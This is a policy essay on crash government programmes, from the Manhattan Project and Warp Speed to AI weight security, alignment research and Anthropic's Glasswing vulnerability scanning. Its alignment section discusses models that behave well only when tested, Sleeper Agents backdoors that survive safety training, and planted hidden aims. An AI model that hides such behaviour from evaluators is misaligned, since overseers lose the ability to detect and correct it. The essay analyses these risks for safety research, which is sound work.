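- **Reporting.** Technical staff would report to the leadership at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings would have their own channel, and staff could formally contest a decision without giving their names.
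- **Pauses.** Both leaders and technical staff could stop the work. The project would need to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.
- **A board.** Congress would give technical experts legal power to approve or block new training runs.
- **Audits.** One team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and a separate one would manage the risks.
- **A geopolitics division.** It would track rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as stolen models or threats of attack.
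- **Verification research.** The project would develop ways to check compliance with a future international agreement.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over the development of their successors.

Several of these measures would have addressed real failures in the Manhattan Project. A geopolitics division could have reported in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and a board could have been required to decide again whether to continue. A formal dissent channel might have carried Szilard's petition past Byrnes. The hard part is protecting the board from a president who wants to go faster and can choose its members. Congress would at least need to give members fixed terms and receive their warnings directly.

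Most of these safeguards don't require the government to own the project. The law could make private developers report dangerous capabilities, accept outside auditors and stop when a regulator told them to. Aschenbrenner's best argument for a merger is the competition between developers. Regulation alone wouldn't end it, but a rule that binds all of them would let each slow down without falling behind the others.

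### Washington's choice in late 2026

The US government has recently moved towards supervising companies. In October, President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force told AI developers to report incidents. The official list of initiatives consists of the Genesis Mission, exports, education and faster permits for data centres. It does not include a state-built model.

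On 30 November the companies themselves asked for more. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government power to block training runs and releases. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, answered that large companies could afford to comply with such rules and small ones couldn't. His objection is a reason to exempt small developers, unless their models are as dangerous as those of large companies.

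Three days later, officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps leave the companies in charge of building the technology, though Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true in 2027 or 2028, particularly after a frightening incident.

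The Manhattan Project's method suits a task that no company will take on and whose success is easy to recognise. It is a poor fit for building general AI, because companies already spend more on that than a government would if it devoted the same share of the economy to it as the United States did to Apollo, and there is no agreed test for whether the result is safe. Governments shouldn't start a national project to win a race, but they should prepare for an emergency in which they have to take over an AI project. They should pass laws in advance on the project's board, pauses in its work and the handling of dissent, and regularly publish an independent estimate of what rivals are doing. An international monopoly on the technology won't be feasible at least until the United States and China can count each other's chips.

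## Running a crash programme for defence

A government can rush a defence into use without taking over the technology that makes the defence necessary. The United States did this against Covid-19 in 2020 with Operation Warp Speed, which left the science and manufacturing largely to private companies. The first vaccine was ready less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genes.

### Operation Warp Speed, step by step

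Companies usually develop a vaccine one stage at a time, because each stage is expensive and shows whether the next is worth paying for. Warp Speed, which the health and defence departments announced on 15 May 2020, accepted a greater risk of waste to save time. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) and *COVID-19* (2021) describe the steps.

1. Choose several kinds of candidate. Officials backed six vaccines based on three technologies. Pfizer's and Moderna's delivered genetic instructions as messenger RNA (mRNA), Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's delivered them inside a harmless virus, and Novavax's and Sanofi's contained a ready-made viral protein. Officials looked for candidates that could enter final trials by November 2020 and reach more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.
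2. Overlap the trials. Every company tested its vaccine on a small group first, but those that reached the final trials, with thousands of volunteers, began them before the early ones had finished. One company spent three weeks reviewing data that it would normally have studied for six months.
3. Manufacture before the results. By January 2021 five of the six companies had started commercial-scale production, although only two had permission to supply their vaccines.
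4. Promise to buy. Pfizer's contract offered $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only after authorisation and delivery. Moderna received payments as it reached agreed milestones, plus $3 a dose for winning authorisation by the end of January.
5. Clear bottlenecks. Officials gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other customers' orders, sped up visas for foreign engineers and asked for 16 military staff to check quality at two plants. By March 2021 the priority orders were starting to crowd out makers of other medicines.
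6. Distribute. The government divided the doses among 64 states, territories and cities, whose hospitals, pharmacies and clinics gave the injections.

The Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's a week later and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. The first two had shown about 95% efficacy in trials. The government had committed at least $20 billion by mid-March, and its purchase orders came to $29.2 billion, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*.

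Manufacturing lagged well behind the science. Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged roughly ten times too high.

Vaccination was slower still. Just over 3 million Americans had received a first dose by the end of 2020, against a goal of 20 million (Axios, *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses*, 2020). Local health departments often didn't know how many doses were coming or when. The federal government had set aside about $340 million to help states and cities prepare, less than 3% of what it had committed to vaccines by then, and $140 million of that was not due until the day after vaccinations began.

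### Why it can make sense to pay for failures

Suppose a government backs six vaccines, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. On average, about four of the six will fail, so an auditor who judged each contract separately would call most of them a waste.

The sixth vaccine matters only if the first five fail, and it raises the chance of success from 83% to 88%. Even that small increase can be worth a great deal. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) estimated that building capacity before approval would let the United States finish vaccinating in July 2021 instead of October, a benefit of about $390 billion. Raising the chance of that benefit by five percentage points is worth nearly $20 billion, while Warp Speed's first production contracts cost between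 $1 billion and $2 billion each.

The $390 billion figure is a forecast from early 2021 that assumed manufacturing capacity would limit the pace of vaccination. But American vaccination slowed that spring because fewer people came forward. Even if the benefit had been several times smaller, the sixth vaccine would still have been a good purchase.

Real candidates are not independent. All six Warp Speed vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein, so all would have failed if that had been the wrong target. Ahuja and colleagues allow for shared failures by multiplying four probabilities:

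P(success) = q₀ × qₚ × qₛ × qⱼ

These are the chances that no problem rules out success at each of four levels: Covid vaccines in general (q₀), the technology (qₚ), the particular version of that technology (qₛ) and the individual vaccine (qⱼ). In August 2020 the economists put q₀ at 0.9, qₛ at 0.8 and qⱼ at 0.5 for a vaccine in final trials. They put qₚ at 0.8 for the two older technologies and 0.6 for mRNA, which regulators had never approved for people. Multiplying the four gives a 22% chance of success for an mRNA vaccine in final trials and 29% for one using an older technology.

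If all six vaccines had been in final trials, with two closely related vaccines for each of the three technologies, these figures give a 74% chance that at least one would have succeeded. If failures had been independent, the chance would have been 84%. Six mRNA vaccines of the same kind would have had only a 43% chance, and adding more would hardly have helped, because there was a 57% chance that a shared problem would stop them all. The first two vaccines to succeed both used mRNA, which the economists had rated lowest of the three, so backing several technologies protected the government against misjudging which was best.

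Candidates can also share a weakness by accident. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca both used a Baltimore factory owned by Emergent BioSolutions. Federal inspectors had found serious quality problems there in April 2020, a month before the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). In March 2021 Emergent told the health department that it had contaminated one company's vaccine with the other's, and the government halted production from April to July. The subcommittee later put the total loss at 525 million doses. The risk that a vaccine will fail its trial is worth taking for speed, but officials could have avoided much of this loss by acting on the inspectors' findings.

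Paying for factories directly can also cost a government less than paying only for success. Suppose two companies each need a $500 million factory, and one has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%. If the government pays only for success, the weaker company needs a $2.5 billion reward to break even. If the government can't tell which company is which, it has to offer both that reward, at an expected cost of $2.5 billion. Paying for both factories directly would cost $1 billion. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend that the buyer cover most of the factory's cost, leave the company some of the risk so that those with almost no chance of success don't apply, and add a reward for speed.

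Pfizer is a partial exception. It built factories at its own risk, with only a promise to buy its vaccine, and won the first authorisation. But even Pfizer did not build enough capacity before approval to supply the world in 2021.

### The year 2000 computer repair

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Banks, power companies and governments had to repair or replace these programs by a deadline that nobody could postpone. The repairs of 2026, which aim to fix software flaws before attackers find them with AI, have no such deadline.

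Programmers already knew how to fix a Year 2000 date error, but it was hard to find every one in old code and then test the repaired system with its clock set forward. Owners tended to underestimate the work. AT&T's estimate of its own costs rose from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's rose from $8 million to $30 million, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The United States spent about $100 billion, of which the federal government paid about $9 billion, and the world spent $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate.

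The US government helped private companies fix the Year 2000 computer problem mainly by getting them to share what they knew. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem recounts that the securities regulator pressed companies to disclose how ready they were, and that President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen in early 1998 to coordinate the effort. Companies feared that a rival or customer would sue if they admitted a problem or passed on a repair that didn't work. An October 1998 law gave legal protection to honest statements about readiness and let competitors exchange information without breaking antitrust law. A second law, in July 1999, gave suppliers up to 90 days to fix a fault before a customer could sue. A United Nations-sponsored centre in Washington helped governments abroad share information.

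Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though the American military lost the use of some spy satellite data for several hours. In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen argued that the lack of serious problems showed the repairs had worked. Sceptics pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done much less also had few problems. Some of those countries depended less on computers, and many could use repairs that software makers had already paid for. According to Deseret News, Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that foreign organisations had also hidden failures out of embarrassment.

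The errors were real, since programmers could reproduce them by changing a computer's date, but owners may not have needed to repair everything in advance. An electricity company could not risk waiting for a failure, but a shop with a faulty invoice program might have fixed it more cheaply in January. Slate notes that the Senate committee's final report avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent. Officials could have prepared for such an inquiry by having some owners keep unrepaired copies of their programs, run them with the clock set forward and record what failed.

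### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. When insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, Congress made the federal government liable for injury claims. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people within eleven weeks.

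The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all. That risk would have been well worth taking in a pandemic like that of 1918, but without a pandemic the vaccine prevented almost no illness.

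The main mistake was to treat making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Some scientists suggested stockpiling the doses until the virus appeared somewhere else. Officials objected that flu could spread across the country faster than they could vaccinate people. That was a serious argument in March, but it was much weaker by October, because the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. As with the Manhattan Project and the German bomb, nobody had set a date to check whether the threat remained.

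### American biodefence after 2001

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence then rose from less than $1 billion to several billion dollars. Some of this money backed promises to buy vaccines and medicines. Project BioShield, a 2004 law, provided $5.6 billion for these purchases over ten years, but the government mostly paid on delivery. VaxGen, a small company with a contract worth about $880 million for a new anthrax vaccine, couldn't bear the risk of development, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. A law enacted that month created an agency to share development costs with companies. The agency later became one of the main funders of Operation Warp Speed.

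The spending also increased the number of people handling dangerous pathogens. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the number of American laboratories at the highest level of containment had risen from 5 to 15 since 2001, counting at least one still in planning. No agency was responsible for knowing how many laboratories there were one level below. Roughly 15,000 people had approval to work with the most dangerous biological agents. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment, and the university didn't report the infection until the following year.

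The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters had come from inside the defence effort, and named Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the government responded to an attack by one insider by giving thousands more people insider access. If each person with access had a one in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, 1,000 such people would produce an average of about one attack a century, and 15,000 would produce about one every seven years.

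Defensive work can also look like preparation for attack. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials called this defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. But the treaty bans developing germ bombs, and a foreign government would have seen the same equipment whether it was meant for defence or attack. The United States had rejected a proposed inspection system for the treaty that July, so other countries had no agreed way to check that the work was defensive.

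The expansion still did some good. GAO notes that the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. The same research might have carried less risk if the government had kept count of the laboratories and licensed fewer of them.

### What a crash programme needs

Five conditions help explain why Warp Speed and the year 2000 repair reached their goals.

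| Condition | Warp Speed | Year 2000 repair | Swine flu | Biodefence after 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known target | One protein on one virus | Faulty dates in software | A virus seen at one army base | Dozens of possible agents |
| A test of success | Illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers | Running the system with its clock set forward | Antibodies in volunteers, with no outbreak to test protection | Mostly animal studies |
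| Parallel routes | Six vaccines, three technologies | Repair, replace or switch off | Four manufacturers of similar vaccines | Many projects, often for different threats |
| A buyer | Federal government | Each system's owner | Federal government | Federal government |
| People able to absorb the result | Too few prepared at first | Owners' programmers and contractors | State and local health departments | Laboratories grew faster than oversight |

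The swine flu programme met most of these conditions and vaccinated people much faster than Warp Speed did at first. It failed because the danger didn't materialise. The conditions can therefore help a government judge whether a crash programme will deliver its product, but the government also has to keep checking whether it still needs that product.

### A sprint to protect model weights

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes an American crash programme of two to three years to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage. Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale he developed with colleagues at RAND, means being able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. He argues that developers underinvest in such protection partly because they fear falling behind competitors.

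The White House would coordinate work in five areas. Defence researchers would help rewrite insecure software, and agencies would share technology that makes hardware hard to tamper with. Developers would screen staff and restrict access to model weights. The government would build a secure data centre, starting with a small pilot that could run models but not carry out their main training. A full-scale version would cost tens of billions of dollars. Intelligence agencies would attack the defences every three months, using break-ins, undisclosed software flaws and real employees' passwords. Nevo wants the tools to be ready for rapid use, even if developers don't adopt all of them immediately.

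The problem this proposal addresses is fairly well understood. Model weights are files in identifiable places, and Nevo lists dozens of ways to reach them, from bribery to signals leaking from equipment. But attackers can change methods once a defence is in place, so the work would have to continue after the crash programme ends.

The mock attacks are a useful test because a successful break-in proves that the defences are inadequate, but a failed one proves little. If a top state's attack would succeed 20% of the time, there is still a 41% chance that four independent exercises in a year would all fail to break in (0.8⁴). The chance of twelve failures in a row over three years is about 7%, so that record would be much stronger evidence that the defences work, provided they had stayed the same.

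One good vaccine was enough, but all five areas of defence have to be sound because an attacker needs only one way in. If each area has an independent 90% chance of being good enough, the chance that all five are is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The sprint should therefore fund competing solutions within each area, especially the weakest.

The government could be the first buyer, since it needs somewhere safe to run its own models. Commercial developers are less certain customers, because strict security slows researchers down and each developer has a reason to wait until its competitors accept the same rules. Congress could deal with this by making the standard compulsory for the most capable models once the pilot has shown that people can work under it. The programme should fund staff training and changes to developers' routines from the start, unlike Warp Speed, which was late to help local clinics.

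Experience with biodefence suggests that the government should keep the number of agency testers small and guard their findings closely, because the testers would learn exactly how to steal the most valuable models. A heavily secured, state-owned data centre full of AI chips could also look to the Chinese government like a weapons project. Publishing the defensive standards and stating what kinds of work the data centre is for would reduce that risk without revealing how to break in.

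### A crash programme for alignment

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond called for a crash effort on alignment. Under his proposal, the government would compel leading developers to disclose their plans and work together on safety. The riskiest training runs could take place only in government data centres cut off from outside networks. Outside researchers would get access to large models to study their internal workings, and the government would train models for its own use.

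Hammond wanted the government to spend several billion dollars on models more powerful than companies could afford, so that researchers would see dangerous behaviour years before it reached the market. That was plausible when GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million to train, but companies now invest so much more that it no longer is. He also wanted the government to pay for research that companies neglect, such as building models that are less efficient but easier to understand, and that part of his plan still makes sense.

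Some of the other conditions could be met. Researchers have several approaches to try in parallel, and a developer would gladly adopt a method that made its models more reliable at little cost. Skilled people are scarce, but AI systems can do a growing share of the work. But the target is less settled than the spike protein was for COVID-19 vaccines, because researchers disagree about which kinds of failure matter most.

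The main obstacle is that nobody has an adequate test of success. The Manhattan Project's physicists did not know at first how to build a bomb, but they would know at once whether it had exploded. A virus behaves the same way in a trial as outside it, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave well only then. "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper, showed that models trained to hide harmful behaviour could keep it through standard safety training. Researchers cannot yet reliably determine whether a model is safe by looking inside it. Hammond notes that when OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of a much older model, only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour.

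Trying several methods in parallel can make a bad test more dangerous. For example, a programme might test six alignment methods, each with a 10% chance of working, using a test that passes every working method and 20% of faulty ones. The chance that at least one method passes is 86%, so the programme will probably have a successful result to announce. But any method that passes has only a 36% chance of working. A deadline and a large budget would add to the pressure to believe the result.

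The best reply is to make the test the programme's first goal. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and challenge others to find it. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model it trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three of four teams identified the aim, and the fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's internals or training data. IFP's $250 million proposal on sabotaged models would repeat such contests on a larger scale. Researchers can also assume that a model is untrustworthy and test whether monitoring and restrictions stop it from doing harm, which is easier to check than what the model is trying to do.

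This reply is partly persuasive, because each contest has a clear winner and later teams can try to beat the score. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, particularly in models more capable than the people testing them. A programme could partly check this by testing its detectors on old models whose natural faults were discovered only later, without telling the testers what those faults were.

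Deliberately making dangerous models also has the same problem as the biodefence laboratories. Hammond accepts some risk that his project would produce a superintelligence. A safer programme would plant faults in the weakest models that suffice for the research, keep a register of everyone with access to the stronger ones, and destroy copies it no longer needs.

Operation Warp Speed's method suits protecting model weights better than it suits alignment. The US government should start the security sprint now with the pilot data centre, and build the full-scale one only if the mock attacks succeed less and less often. For alignment, it should first spend hundreds of millions of dollars on tests, and commit billions to competing methods only once those tests can find faults that nobody planted. Both programmes need a fixed date when people who don't run them decide whether they should continue.

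## Repairing software before attackers have the same AI

In 2026 Anthropic held back a model that was unusually good at breaking into software and let selected defenders use it first. This is the best test so far of whether denying a technology to others can give a crash defensive effort enough time to work. The restriction was Anthropic's own choice rather than an export control, and nobody knew when attackers would have a similar model.

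The defenders were looking for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker steal data, crash a program or take control of a computer. To remove one, someone has to find it, check that it is real and tell the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers then write a correction, or patch, which users have to install. AI sped up finding flaws far more than it sped up any of the later steps.

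### From Project Glasswing to wider access

Project Glasswing began on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not on sale. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could also use it. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

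On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla alone had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many in the power, water and health care sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Hours later the Trump administration signed an executive order on AI security, according to CyberScoop.

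Ten days after the expansion, the Commerce Department's order cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including defenders. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back when the order ended, but Anthropic was still arranging access for other Glasswing partners, as the security company Fluid Attacks noted.

In July the US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. A clearinghouse becomes more useful when many people search the same code with similar models, because it can merge reports of the same flaw before they reach a maintainer.

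Anthropic then widened access in stages. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code but received only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second access programme and opened it to many more security workers. Two days later it offered free scans to open-source projects. That month the maintainers of PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed flaws in it.

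### What each number counts

The published totals seem to contradict one another because they come from two separate efforts. Glasswing partners searched their own products and other code they rely on, and outsiders can see little of what they found. Anthropic also scanned open-source programs itself. Its public dashboard of the results, Anthropic (2026), was last updated on 2 November.

| Figure | What it counts |
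|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that surveyed partners found and verified from April to July |
| 9,300 | Known patches from the partners' and Anthropic's work together, by early October |
| 37,966 | Everything Claude flagged in Anthropic's open-source scans, before any checking |
| 6,009 | Findings from those scans that outside security firms confirmed, out of 6,376 they reviewed |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to open-source maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check |
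| 629 | Reported findings that maintainers have patched |
| 217 | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger |

The partners' total comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). CNA reported that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Scaling the total up to all of the project's roughly 200 partners would give a similar answer, but only if those that didn't reply had found as much as those that did. The 9,300 patches are about 7% of the flaws found by partners and Anthropic. That is a minimum, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

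The figure of 217 comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and called the result a staggering failure. It also noted that the ledger had added only 15 fixes since September, but nearly 12,000 new findings.

Anthropic's dashboard shows more patching than the ledger, though still not much. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sources and found that the ledger's 217 patched flaws are among the dashboard's 629. The ledger listed another 4,866 findings as disclosed to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Together these make 5,083, almost exactly the number that Anthropic says it reported, so the ledger probably still lists about 410 patched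 flaws as only disclosed. Between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15.

VulnCheck's denominator is also too large because it includes findings that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they received. The ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of its own findings. VulnCheck had instead taken them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic delayed. In September, however, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched during the delay, before Anthropic reported them.

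Outsiders can't learn from any of this how the partners are doing, and the partners' effort is much larger. The security researcher Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). There is a good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but that reason doesn't apply to a partner's total number of patches. Anthropic could require partners to disclose that total as a condition of access.

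### Where the work got stuck

Checking the findings was the first bottleneck. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the open-source findings by November. Of the 6,009 they confirmed, 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it had not yet reported many real flaws because it lacked the capacity.

Sending reports without review leaves the checking to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck says curl has published, the project judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Since 26 October curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, because it receives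 so many from all sources.

OpenSSL, which maintains encryption software, had a better experience. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). He found them most useful when they included a working exploit, a program that attacks using the reported flaw, because an engineer could then confirm the problem immediately.

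Testers hired to assess an early version of the new scanner rated 85 of 97 serious findings fit to report, and only one invalid. This result probably differs from curl's because projects vary in how many flaws remain to be found, and because a tester may accept a bug as real when the maintainer knows that no attacker can reach it. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

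People who find a software flaw usually give its maintainers 90 days before publishing it, which protects users while the maintainers work on a patch. Reports from the new scanner carry no such deadline unless Anthropic later confirms them. This is fair to volunteers who never asked for a deadline, but it means a real flaw can remain unfixed indefinitely.

The high and critical flaws that maintainers had fixed by May took two weeks on average to patch. AI can help write patches, but a patch that looks right may be wrong. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University gave AI agents 112 real flaws to repair. The best Claude model they tried stopped about 90% of the crashes, but its patches passed the maintainers' own tests only about 61% of the time. One patch for PHP stopped a crash by rejecting any unusual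 input, which also broke requests that PHP is supposed to handle.

A smaller study found worse results on harder flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two leading models on six complex vulnerabilities and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and changed nothing else. Few patches met this standard. The six cases were chosen for their difficulty, so they can't give a general failure rate, but the results are a good reason to have an engineer who knows the code review each patch.

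Human developers on a security training platform also got about a quarter of more than 800,000 attempted fixes wrong, according to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*. Neither study gave people and AI the same flaws to fix, so the results don't allow a fair comparison.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster than open-source volunteers. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and didn't need to persuade anyone else to accept their fixes.

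Even after a fix is released, the flaw remains dangerous on every computer that still runs the old version. The October fixes to PHP, for example, protect a website only once its owner or hosting company installs them. The credit rating company Moody's found that flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. The AI model Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at an estimated $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Delays in installing a patch therefore become more dangerous once it is published.

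### When safeguards block defenders

A request to exploit a flaw can come from a criminal or from an engineer checking a repair. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's public models therefore refuse most cybersecurity work, though developers can use them to find and fix flaws in their own code. Everyone else has to apply for one of three levels of access.

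| Level | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals; answer within days | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only; review takes weeks | Authorised mock attacks, but nothing that causes physical harm or mass disruption |
| Specialized | A few organisations, vetted together with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers, with the fewest limits |

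The arrangement still shuts out some useful people. Anthropic says independent researchers can get only the Defense level, while permission to test exploits comes with the Red Team level. A volunteer who receives an unchecked report may therefore be unable to use the best model for the test that would show most quickly whether the report is correct. Some organisations will also object to a rule that lets Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, though the company expects to offer an alternative.

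In Anthropic's own tests, the Defense level blocked 46 of 50 simulated attacks, while the Red Team level blocked none. At the Red Team level, the model completed 34 attacks, as many as with no safeguards. Once an organisation has Red Team access, protection against these attacks depends on choosing trustworthy users and monitoring what they do. This justifies vetting organisations carefully, but Anthropic could safely give maintainers a narrower permission to test exploits only against their own projects.

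### Using the diffusion lag

Project Glasswing follows a general argument about what to do when a dangerous capability can't be contained for long. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that developers with the most computing power stay ahead even as falling costs let more people reach a given level of performance. Those developers will therefore probably discover a dangerous capability first, which gives society some warning before it spreads.

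Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this period an adaptation buffer. She argues that trying to keep advanced AI from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls and still fail, so governments should use the buffer to strengthen defences. Her argument doesn't depend on denying anyone access, since others take time to catch up anyway. Holding back a model can lengthen that time a little.

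Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, restricting it gave defenders no extra time. Anthropic accepts that public models could already find large numbers of flaws. But Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. In July the best open-weight model was still far worse than leading closed ones at exploiting browser flaws. The restriction therefore seems to have delayed access to the more important skill, turning flaws into attacks.

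Attackers will catch up at different times. A well-funded state can use a new model when each attack costs thousands of dollars, while many criminals will wait until it is cheap. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of exploits fell at the same rate, one that costs $2,000 now would cost about $150 in a year and $12 in two. The estimate comes from benchmark tests, so exploit costs may not follow the same trend.

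### How much margin is left

A simple calculation shows whether the lag is long enough. If L is the lag in months from the time defenders get access, then:

margin = L − (time to find + time to check and report + time to write a patch + time to install it)

Most partners found hundreds of serious flaws within a month, so finding flaws takes 1 month. Writing a fix takes half a month by Anthropic's average, and installing it takes 3 months by Moody's figure. Nobody has published a typical time for checking and reporting flaws, so I assume 1 month. The total is 5.5 months.

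In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It could happen sooner, because Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the leading ones by about four months on average in 2026.

The margin applies only to a typical system, and many will get the patch later. Suppose half of the systems that will ever get the patch have it three months after it is ready, half of the rest after another three, and so on. If a share q never get it, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is q + (1 − q) × 0.5^((L − 2.5)/3), provided the lag L is at least the 2.5 months it takes to produce the patch.

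| Lag, months | Margin, months | Still exposed if all systems eventually get the patch | Still exposed if a quarter never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.5 | 71% | 78% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 45% | 58% |
| 12 | 6.5 | 11% | 33% |

A small positive margin therefore leaves nearly half of all systems exposed. If a quarter never get the patch, at least 25% will stay exposed however long the lag. The owners of those systems need other protection, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet or replacing them. Among the rest, cutting the typical installation time from three months to one would reduce the share exposed with a six-month lag from 45% to 9%.

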